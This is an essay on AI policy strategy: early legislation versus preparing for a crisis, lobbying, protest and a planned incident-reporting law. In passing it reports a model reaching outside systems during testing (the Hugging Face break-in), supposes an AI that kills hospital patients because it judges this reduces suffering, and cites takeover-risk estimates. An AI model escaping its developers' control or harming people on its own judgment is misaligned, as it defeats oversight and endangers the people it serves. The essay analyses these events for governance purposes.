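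They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. They concede that information from these measures could lead to stricter rules, but only if it persuaded policymakers that those were necessary.

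The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, since Bommasani's group also supported incident reporting and testing. Events in 2026 suggest that more evidence would not be enough to get a law passed. Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in gave Congress much better evidence of dangerous abilities than it had in 2024, but Congress still passed no law.

### Why an early rule might backfire

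An early rule can be wrong because legislators misjudge where the technology is going. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping and became mostly obsolete as people began copying music on personal computers. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its underlying system. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a fixed limit can miss important models. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 still used the same $100 million threshold.

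Legislators often find it hard to correct a mistake. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so an agency that can update a definition itself will usually react faster. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass and warns that it may lock institutions into the wrong approach. But when a delay to parts of the act was proposed, the EU provisionally agreed to one within about six months. Loosening an early rule may be easier than tightening it, because loosening pleases the companies it covers.

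An early rule may also be too weak. Its supporters usually have to accept whatever their opponents will allow, and those opponents can later cite the weak law as proof that the problem is under control. The danger is greatest if a federal law also overrides state laws. Winter and Bullock criticise the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025, because it would have removed the states' rules without replacing them.

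Finally, an early campaign can polarise the issue. One party's supporters could then reject even a well-designed rule after a crisis. The industry may also organise against the campaign, and it has much more money than most safety groups.

A failed campaign can still help a later one succeed. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2025 he signed a narrower AI safety bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The first bill had made the subject familiar, and the debate over it had shown which provisions Newsom would accept.

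### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy restrictions on AI for now, while rapidly building their ability to regulate it later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and could do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to manage it.
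- Governments will have to oversee it, because it will have military uses.
- Building the institutions to do so takes years.

If these assumptions are right, governments should start by requiring developers to send confidential reports to an agency, publish less sensitive facts and let independent auditors check both. They should also protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts and help companies guard their models against theft. Congress should let an agency define which models count as "frontier", and could pass rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears.

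The word "radical" refers to how much governments should be willing to spend. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify almost any realistic public expense. They expect the burden on companies to be small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration abandoned would have had about five companies each send the government one email every few months.

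Critics object that a government with more power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that elected officials can supervise the agencies. They leave out broader emergency powers because a president could abuse them, and cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example. But without those powers, an agency could learn that a model was extremely dangerous and still lack the authority to stop it. It would have to wait for Congress or stretch an old law, as the Commerce Department did with Claude Fable 5.

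Bullock (2026) defends the strategy in a shorter article, and two readers raise further difficulties in the comments. One says that a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency that also deals with technology. If presidents can dismiss the leaders of such agencies at will, it will be harder to build a lasting body of experts. The other reader points out that governments still have to decide when to use the powers they have prepared. Conditional rules partly solve this by setting the trigger in advance, but a trigger doesn't help if nobody can measure how close the danger is.

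Barnett's more basic objection would be that postponing restrictions keeps a government's options open only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. If a company trains a catastrophically dangerous model during the wait, governments may permanently lose the option of preventing it. Winter and Bullock worry more that hasty rules would slow useful innovation and be hard to repeal. They disagree mostly about which kind of irreversibility is more likely.

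### Leicht's case against wake-up calls

Many advocates expect a crisis to make their preferred policy possible. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that relying on this is risky, because sudden alarm can lead a government to invest heavily in an outdated solution. His main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications along France's border with Germany. Germany's behaviour in the 1930s alarmed French leaders, who intensified work on defences suited to the previous war. In 1940, German tanks went around the line through the Ardennes.

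Leicht also gives several reasons why a useful crisis might never come:

- Safeguards may stop minor criminals while failing against a skilled and determined group. The first serious attack could then be very large.
- The public pays little attention to disasters that nearly happen.
- AI may reduce hiring a little each month, with no single event to put on a front page.
- Investigators may discover AI's role in an attack or an epidemic only after public attention has moved on.

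If a crisis does come, it may concern the wrong problem. For example, a fake video that causes a market panic could lead only to rules on fake videos. Leicht thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians then take positions they are reluctant to abandon later.

The events of 2026 support some of this. After Mythos, the US government built its review of new models around hacking, the danger it had just seen. But the Hugging Face break-in made headlines despite doing little damage, so near-disasters sometimes get public attention too. Congress also received stronger proposals in the months after July, which suggests that the first shock did not settle everyone's position.

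Leicht still favours preparation, but he wants advocates to rely less on a crisis and to prepare for more than one kind, partly by working with groups such as unions that a crisis over jobs would bring to the centre of the debate.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show what the choice depends on. Suppose a small group wants one particular law and can either push for it now or prepare for a crisis. Pushing now has a 5% chance of success. Preparing gives up that chance, but it raises the chance that a usable crisis would lead to the law from 15% to 50%, a gain of 35 percentage points.

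Preparation helps only if a usable crisis occurs in time. If the probability of this is *c*, preparing adds 0.35 × *c* to the chance of getting the law, while pushing adds 0.05. The two are equal when *c* = 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%. If *c* is 40%, preparing adds 14 percentage points, almost three times as much as pushing. If *c* is 10%, it adds only 3.5 points, and pushing is better.

(A law that passes now cannot also pass in a crisis, so this slightly overstates the value of pushing. Correcting for it lowers the break-even point from 14.3% to 14.0%.)

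Advocates can easily overestimate *c*, because a usable crisis has to meet several conditions. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a severe AI incident in time, a 70% chance that people then quickly recognise AI's role, and a 50% chance that the incident concerns the problem this law addresses. The probability of all three is 21%. Preparation is still the better choice, but by a much smaller margin than if *c* were 60%.

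A closing window lowers *c* further. Suppose usable crises arrive at random, with a 20% chance of at least one in any year. If the window stays open for three years, the chance of a crisis in time is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). If it closes after one year, the chance is 20%. The two options break even if the window stays open for a little over eight months, so the group should push now if it will close sooner. If preparation takes a year, the window has to stay open for about 20 months to break even.

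The result also depends on how the two plans affect each other. The table shows how many percentage points each plan adds to the chance of getting the law when *c* is 40%.

| Assumption | Pushing adds | Preparing adds | Preparing wins if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5 | 14 | 14% |
| Pushing also raises success in a crisis from 15% to 35% | 13 | 14 | 33% |
| Pushing polarises the issue and lowers success in a crisis from 15% to 5% | 1 | 14 | 11% |
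| Preparing raises success in a crisis only from 15% to 25% | 5 | 4 | 50% |

In the second row, the early campaign produces a draft bill, allies and a better understanding of the opposition, which gives the group over half the benefit of preparing. The two plans are then almost equally good. If pushing now prepared the group just as well, it would always be the better plan, because it would also have the 5% chance of immediate success. In practice, the early campaign for SB 1047 seems to have helped a later one.

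The last row may be closer to reality than the first. Only about 10–30% of severe crises seem to lead to large and lasting change, so a 50% chance of success for a prepared group is optimistic. The comparison also gives equal value to a law passed now and one passed in a crisis. If the early law were twice as valuable, perhaps because it took effect before somebody trained a dangerous model, the original break-even point would double to about 29%. If crisis laws tend to be stronger, the break-even point would instead fall below its original value.

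The 5% will change too. A new Congress takes office in January 2027 with several bills already drafted, so the chance of passing some AI law may be much higher than it was a year earlier. A group that has spent the past year preparing should probably push then, even without a new crisis.

### Policies worth having under either view

Some policies are useful whether the window is closing or a crisis is coming, and would cost little if AI progress stalled. Barnett, Casper and colleagues, Winter and Bullock, and Chan and colleagues start from different assumptions but overlap considerably in what they recommend:

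- **Reports to the government.** Developers would report what their models can do, serious incidents and how much of their research AI performs. Officials could use this to write a better law now or to react faster in an emergency.
- **Whistleblower protection.** California's 2025 law specifically protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI workers who report serious dangers even if no one has broken a law.
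- **Independent testing and government expertise.** Auditors and officials who test models every year will notice an unusual result sooner than people hired after an accident. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart.
- **Security for model weights.** No government can restrain a model once a rival has stolen it, and companies want to protect their property anyway.
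- **Tools for checking international agreements.** Research on telling training apart from ordinary use would take years, so negotiators cannot wait for a crisis to begin it. Sharing basic information with China would help as well.
- **Emergency plans.** Governments can rehearse a loss of control or a sudden acceleration of AI research at little cost.

Chip controls are harder to agree on. Barnett wants new chips to carry location trackers that owners cannot switch off, and wants small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. These measures would keep a future limit on training possible, and the trackers would also help enforce existing export controls. But people who distrust governments may see the measures as surveillance, and people who reject limits on training would have to accept restrictions to preserve an option they never intend to use.

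Even cheap policies that experts agree on can be hard to pass. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to create a federal testing programme had been treated as a "messaging bill" with no serious chance of becoming law.

The hardest question is whether governments should already have a legal power to stop a dangerous model. Chan and colleagues want officials to develop ways to pause particular AI research projects, but they warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except the one it favours. Congress could reduce this risk with a time limit and quick court review. If Congress doesn't create this power in advance, the next president who faces an emergency will probably improvise one.

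## Which ways of influencing policy work, and when?

People who want a particular AI policy can write proposals in advance, advise officials, lobby and donate, campaign in public, or organise inside AI companies. These methods work at different times. A detailed proposal attracts little interest in a quiet year but can become law soon after a crisis. Lobbyists tend to do best when few voters are following the issue.

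### Ready-made proposals

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that "only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change" (reprinted in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises*, 2023). He thought that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around", so he wanted free-market thinkers to develop alternatives and keep them available until politicians needed them.

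The usual example is the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank. Moore (2025) recounts in *Waging the War of Ideas* that the businessman Antony Fisher planned to enter Parliament until the economist Friedrich Hayek persuaded him to win over journalists, academics and policymakers first. Fisher founded the institute in 1955 and funded it with profits from mass poultry farming. It argued for free markets for more than two decades before the inflation and strikes of the 1970s discredited existing economic policies. Two weeks after taking office in May 1979, Margaret Thatcher wrote to the institute's director that "the debt we owe you is immense".

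A thank-you letter is weak evidence of influence, and so is *Lady Thatcher and the IEA*, in which the Institute of Economic Affairs quotes Thatcher saying that it all "started with ideas". Jackson (2026), in *Intellectual Histories of Neoliberalism and their Limits*, reviews historians' doubts about such influence. Richard Vinen thinks ministers and civil servants mattered far more than think tanks. Aled Davies points to changes in banking and global capital markets that had already undermined the old economic model, and Jim Tomlinson argues that the decline of industry caused much of the upheaval for which people credit or blame Thatcher.

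Jackson replies with cases in which historians can trace a policy to a pamphlet. In 1980 the Adam Smith Institute, another free-market think tank, published a pamphlet by the local councillor Michael Forsyth, proposing that councils let private firms compete to run their services. Thatcher's policy unit ordered 20,000 copies for Conservative councils, and the government made such competition compulsory for more and more services. David Soskin, who ran a chain of nurseries, wrote a pamphlet on childcare for the same institute and soon joined Prime Minister John Major's policy unit. Major's government introduced nursery vouchers in 1995.

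Tesseyman (1999), in *The New Right Think Tanks and Policy Change in the UK*, tested whether think tanks influenced bus deregulation, school reform and private prisons. They had some influence on all three, but as members of wider alliances, and sometimes only by changing the general climate of ideas.

These cases support having a proposal ready more than they support waiting for a crisis. Neither council tendering nor nursery vouchers was a response to a sudden emergency, and both needed a sympathetic government. Even that wasn't always enough. Free-market writers had promoted school vouchers since the 1960s, but Keith Joseph, Thatcher's education secretary and close ally, dropped the idea in 1983. The crisis of the 1970s did help Friedman's own theory of controlling inflation through the money supply, but Thatcher's government had enormous trouble applying it. Advocates of AI policy would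 do well to test their proposals before an emergency, though they are unlikely to have the 24 years that the institute had.

Chatham House recommends several preparations for an AI crisis:

- Governments draft agreements with fixed core duties and optional parts that they can choose to suit the crisis.
- AI safety institutes get a formal role in emergencies, with staff close to political leaders.
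- Officials and technical experts in rival countries set up private channels for talking to each other.
- Legislatures create emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions, subject to courts and transparency rules.
- Allied governments agree how they will jointly investigate the cause of an incident.

Its main example of a ready-made agreement is a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration that warm the climate. American-led negotiators had a draft years before countries adopted it in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment. But they were amending a treaty that every country had already joined, and manufacturers had substitutes for the gases. AI has no comparable treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that attempts to build institutions and monitoring from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail, so giving existing safety institutes a role in crises is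 probably worth more than drafting a treaty that nobody is in place to carry out. Drafts can also become outdated. A text about models that run in large data centres might be useless if the crisis came from a model that runs on a laptop.

### Advice from inside government

An expert who already works for a minister can explain an incident within hours, while outsiders are still asking for a meeting. Richard Ngo's case for policy work relies mainly on this kind of influence.

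Officials sometimes act on good advice. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2024) studied 30 American cities that had tested small improvements to their letters and other messages. The cities adopted the tested version only 27% of the time, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. They were much more likely to adopt a change to a message they already sent than to start sending a new one.

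These measures were cheap and had no organised opponents, so advice on AI will usually achieve less. The American results still suggest that advisers should look for an existing process to modify. After Claude Mythos, for example, the White House assigned model testing to the National Security Agency, which already had hacking experts.

Advisers can lose their influence when the politician they worked for leaves office. *The Market for Political Influence* cites research by Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012), who found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when the senator left. An adviser on AI policy could reduce this risk by getting to know career civil servants and members of both parties.

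Contacts seem to matter less when agencies write detailed rules. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of each group's suggested wording appeared in the final rules, and found that groups that employed former officials did no better than others. Since agencies often copy suggested wording, a small group with a well-written comment may influence a rule without knowing anyone important.

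Working inside government is most useful in the first days of a crisis, but experts have to join and earn trust beforehand. It can also backfire, because advisers may help carry out a policy they cannot criticise in public. For instance, officials who helped write the unpublished American framework for reviewing AI models could not tell outsiders about its weaknesses.

### Lobbying and campaign money

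Money buys less influence in Washington than most people assume. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) examined 98 issues and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. According to Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine, the side with more lobbyists, donations and money won only half the time. The main obstacle to change was the system's strong bias towards existing policy.

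Money might have more influence on which issues Congress considers at all. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in its review of the book that resources got groups a place in the debate, while the problems of poor people hardly appeared. A study of issues that already have lobbyists leaves out issues that never attract any.

Lobbying can be profitable even if it rarely changes the result. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) studied all the energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress. Lobbying spending had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but the average return was more than 130%. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, Kang puts the increase in the chance of passage at 0.05%. If that means 0.05 percentage points, lobbying for a clause worth $1 billion to a company would be worth $500,000 on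 average, which could easily exceed the cost. The same increase would barely help a safety group that needs one particular law to pass.

Companies may have more influence when they defend themselves against a large bill. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research on an American climate bill that failed in 2009–2010. Firms that expected to lose money from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain. AI developers opposing a strict law would have the same advantage, and would also benefit from the general bias towards existing policy.

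Donations seem better at getting a meeting than at changing a decision. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members. The members were all donors, but the group told only some offices this, chosen at random. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when their offices had been told. By contrast, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no advantage for donors who asked American municipalities for public records. The results are compatible, because officials have a legal duty to answer records requests but can choose whom to meet.

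The Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo* summarises the largest test of whether companies benefit from their donations. From nearly 19,000 elections, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked at the very close ones, in which luck largely decides the winner. Companies' share prices did no better when a candidate they had supported narrowly won than when one narrowly lost. The researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value. For an AI company worth $1 trillion, however, 0.3% is $3 billion, far more than any industry has spent on an American election. The test would also miss the effect of fear, because if both candidates avoid AI regulation since a wealthy group might attack them, the industry benefits whoever wins.

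*Informational Lobbying*, a review of this research, describes the evidence as considerably worse than in other social sciences. Still, a safety group that cannot outspend the industry is at less of a disadvantage than the budgets suggest. Lobbying probably works best in quiet periods and in the year after a crisis, when officials settle details that few voters follow. It can backfire when the spending itself draws public attention. The AI industry's heavy spending in the 2026 midterms achieved little.

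### Public campaigns and protest

Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that an accident will act as a warning shot only if people already believe such an event would show AI to be dangerous, recognise it quickly, and know what to do next. They conclude that public education has to come before the accident.

Suppose an AI system that manages intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients in different hospitals because it concludes that this reduces suffering. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and relatives might suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public will have lost interest or settled on another explanation.

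American officials' narrow reaction to Mythos fits this argument well, because they already knew what a hacking tool could do to a bank or a power grid. But the argument is hard to disprove, because its supporters can explain any accident that fails to change policy by saying that campaigners had not done enough to prepare the public.

Organisers of the Montgomery bus boycott turned one of two very similar events into a national cause, partly by choosing which one to use. In March 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Claudette Colvin, a black teenager, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, but no boycott followed. When police arrested Rosa Parks for the same thing that December, a local women's group that had been planning a boycott for over a year printed tens of thousands of leaflets overnight. Local leaders also thought that Parks, a respected adult, would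 win more sympathy. The boycott lasted 381 days, until the city had to desegregate its buses.

A triggering event doesn't have to be a disaster. European campaigners had been organising against genetically modified crops since the 1980s, so they already had members, arguments and media contacts when the first large shipments arrived from America in the late 1990s. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, although nobody had shown that the existing ones had harmed a consumer.

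Protests can also affect elections. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, so the researchers could compare otherwise similar areas with larger and smaller rallies. Each additional protester brought the Republicans roughly 7 to 14 more votes in the 2010 election, and members of Congress from areas with larger rallies voted more conservatively.

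Whether protests help their cause depends a great deal on whether they are peaceful. Omar Wasow (2020) found that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties by 1.6–2.5%, while violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. By this estimate, this shift probably decided that year's presidential election.

Campaigns are unlikely to convert many opponents. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that leaflets, calls and visits had on average no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. Campaigns seem to achieve more by getting existing supporters to act. This is encouraging for AI safety groups, because many Americans already say they want AI rules.

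### Pressure from inside AI companies

Developers depend on a small number of skilled employees who could easily find another job. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Within months, faster than most legislatures could have acted, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It then promised not to build AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

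Employees don't always use their power to strengthen oversight. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Many employees also had a financial interest in his return, because his dismissal had put a sale of their shares in doubt.

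Staff pressure may be most useful just after an incident, when employees can say whether similar things have happened before. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But the employees who care most about safety may resign in protest, leaving behind colleagues who care less. Employees' leverage is also likely to shrink as AI takes over research, because a walkout does less damage to a company whose models can do the work.

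### Should advocates work quietly or in public?

Groups that advise officials often avoid talking about extinction because they fear losing access. Many have thought carefully about how a particular audience would react, and a minister who thinks a group is alarmist may never read its proposals. But if every respectable group leaves the danger out of its public documents, officials may reasonably conclude that experts aren't worried about it.

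Whittlestone suggests that advocates can work on measures that reduce AI risk and also serve goals a government already has, such as preparing for cyberattacks. The benefit has to be real, because officials who find that a group has misled them about its aims will stop trusting it.

Different organisations can also do different jobs. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a major motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of the protest also became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Radical campaigners can therefore make moderate ones look reasonable, at least when the protest is peaceful. An organisation that tries to be both radical and moderate may alarm officials while still seeming too cautious to protesters.

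### How often should they raise the alarm?

People take warnings less seriously after false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more Americans in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12–29%. An AI safety group that describes every strange output as a near-catastrophe could likewise be ignored when it gives an important warning.

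Staying quiet until the evidence is overwhelming also carries a risk, because people get used to gradual change. Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2025) showed people the same warming trend either as a graph of rising temperatures or as a record of whether a lake froze each winter. Those who saw the lake record thought climate change was having a larger effect. A twice-yearly report on which dangerous tasks AI can now do might similarly make change more noticeable than a constant stream of test scores would.

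Advocates can protect their credibility by announcing in advance which observations would worry them and which would not. If a model later does something they listed as worrying, they can point to the earlier announcement. They can also say when a well-publicised incident is not on that list, which makes their other warnings more believable.

### One party or both?

When one party is about to control Congress, working with that party alone can be enough to pass a law, but the other party may later undo it. The Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, a large expansion of health insurance, in 2010 with no Republican votes. By 2017 millions of people relied on it, and a repeal attempt failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 also passed with only Democratic votes. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its clean-energy subsidies early, even though much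 of the investment had gone to Republican districts.

An AI safety law would probably be even easier to repeal, because few people would know that it had protected them. President Trump can also veto federal bills until January 2029, so advocates practically have to seek Republican votes in Congress. In a state such as California, where Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office, they can pass a law without Republican votes.

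### Is political will or finished policy scarcer?

Some advocates argue that AI safety has enough proposals and too few politicians willing to adopt them. For instance, experts have long recommended that companies selling synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. The White House endorsed the idea in 2025, but a year later no American law required it. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society.

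Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, roughly estimates a 45% risk that AI takes over if companies and governments try about as hard to prevent this as they do now, and a 19% risk under a strong, well-run international agreement. Nobody can check these estimates, but even if they are right, much of the benefit depends on how well governments carry out the agreement, which takes expertise as well as political will.

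Critics argue that tests which work on current models might fail on models that keep learning after release, so the existing proposals may be unfinished. They also warn that politicians who grow alarmed before they have a good plan might pass a bad law or decide to race. They add that research into which arguments persuade people can make each hour of advocacy more effective, so cutting research to pay for advocacy could be counterproductive.

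The events of 2026 suggest that the best way to influence policy depends on whether political will or good drafts are scarcer. In June, the Commerce Department wanted to act against Claude Fable 5 but had no suitable law. By autumn, members of Congress could choose from about a dozen AI proposals, but their leaders did not want a law. Advocates need more people persuading politicians in quiet periods, but the quality of the available drafts becomes decisive once politicians are ready to act.

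### A timeline for incident reporting

An incident-reporting law would require developers to tell a government office when a model causes serious harm or escapes their control. California has such a law, but Congress has not passed one.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for how long each stage of policymaking takes. On 7 May 2021 a cyberattack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline. Within three weeks, the agency responsible for pipeline security used its existing powers to order operators to report attacks within 12 hours. Congress passed a wider reporting law ten months after the attack, but most of the law's requirements could not take effect until officials wrote a detailed rule. That rule was due by October 2025, and officials then postponed it to May 2026.

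Before a crisis, advocates write the full bill and test it on past incidents. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill should cover any test in which a model reaches an outside system. It could require a brief notice within 72 hours of discovery and a full report within 15 days. Because OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in, the bill should also require developers to keep records and monitor their tests.

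The bill should cover near misses too. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The government then created a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, because pilots were reluctant to report errors to the agency that could punish them. An AI law could similarly protect developers from fines for near misses they report promptly.

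In the same quiet period, advocates recruit sponsors from both parties and find an office able to receive the reports. Two or three developers could test the form voluntarily. Lawyers prepare a short version that the executive branch can adopt immediately, such as a reporting clause in federal contracts.

In the first three days after an incident, technical experts publish what is and isn't known about it, and advisers give officials the contract clause. Campaigners and AI company employees ask for the same measure, so that politicians don't have to choose between several. The sponsors introduce the bill within about two weeks and try to attach it to legislation that Congress has to pass, such as a spending bill. Congress passed the cyber reporting law as part of a spending bill, after an attempt to include it in the annual defence bill failed.

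Advocates also need to decide beforehand what they would give up. They might accept a longer deadline for the full report, or agree to keep commercially sensitive details secret. They should not agree to override stricter state laws or to exempt incidents that occur during tests, because tests produce many of the most informative incidents.

In the following year, public attention moves on while officials write the rule, so companies' lobbyists gain influence. Safety groups respond with precise wording that the agency can copy, and ask Congress to pay for staff to read the reports. After six months they check whether the system works. Thousands of trivial reports would suggest that the definition is too broad, while no reports at all might mean that companies have stopped looking for problems. The agency can then correct the rule and publish the number and type of incidents, which gives journalists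 and legislators a regular reason to return to the subject.

If the bill fails, its supporters can add the new incident to their test cases and propose the same text in a state legislature. They can also continue the voluntary reports, so the next Congress can see which parts of the system already work.
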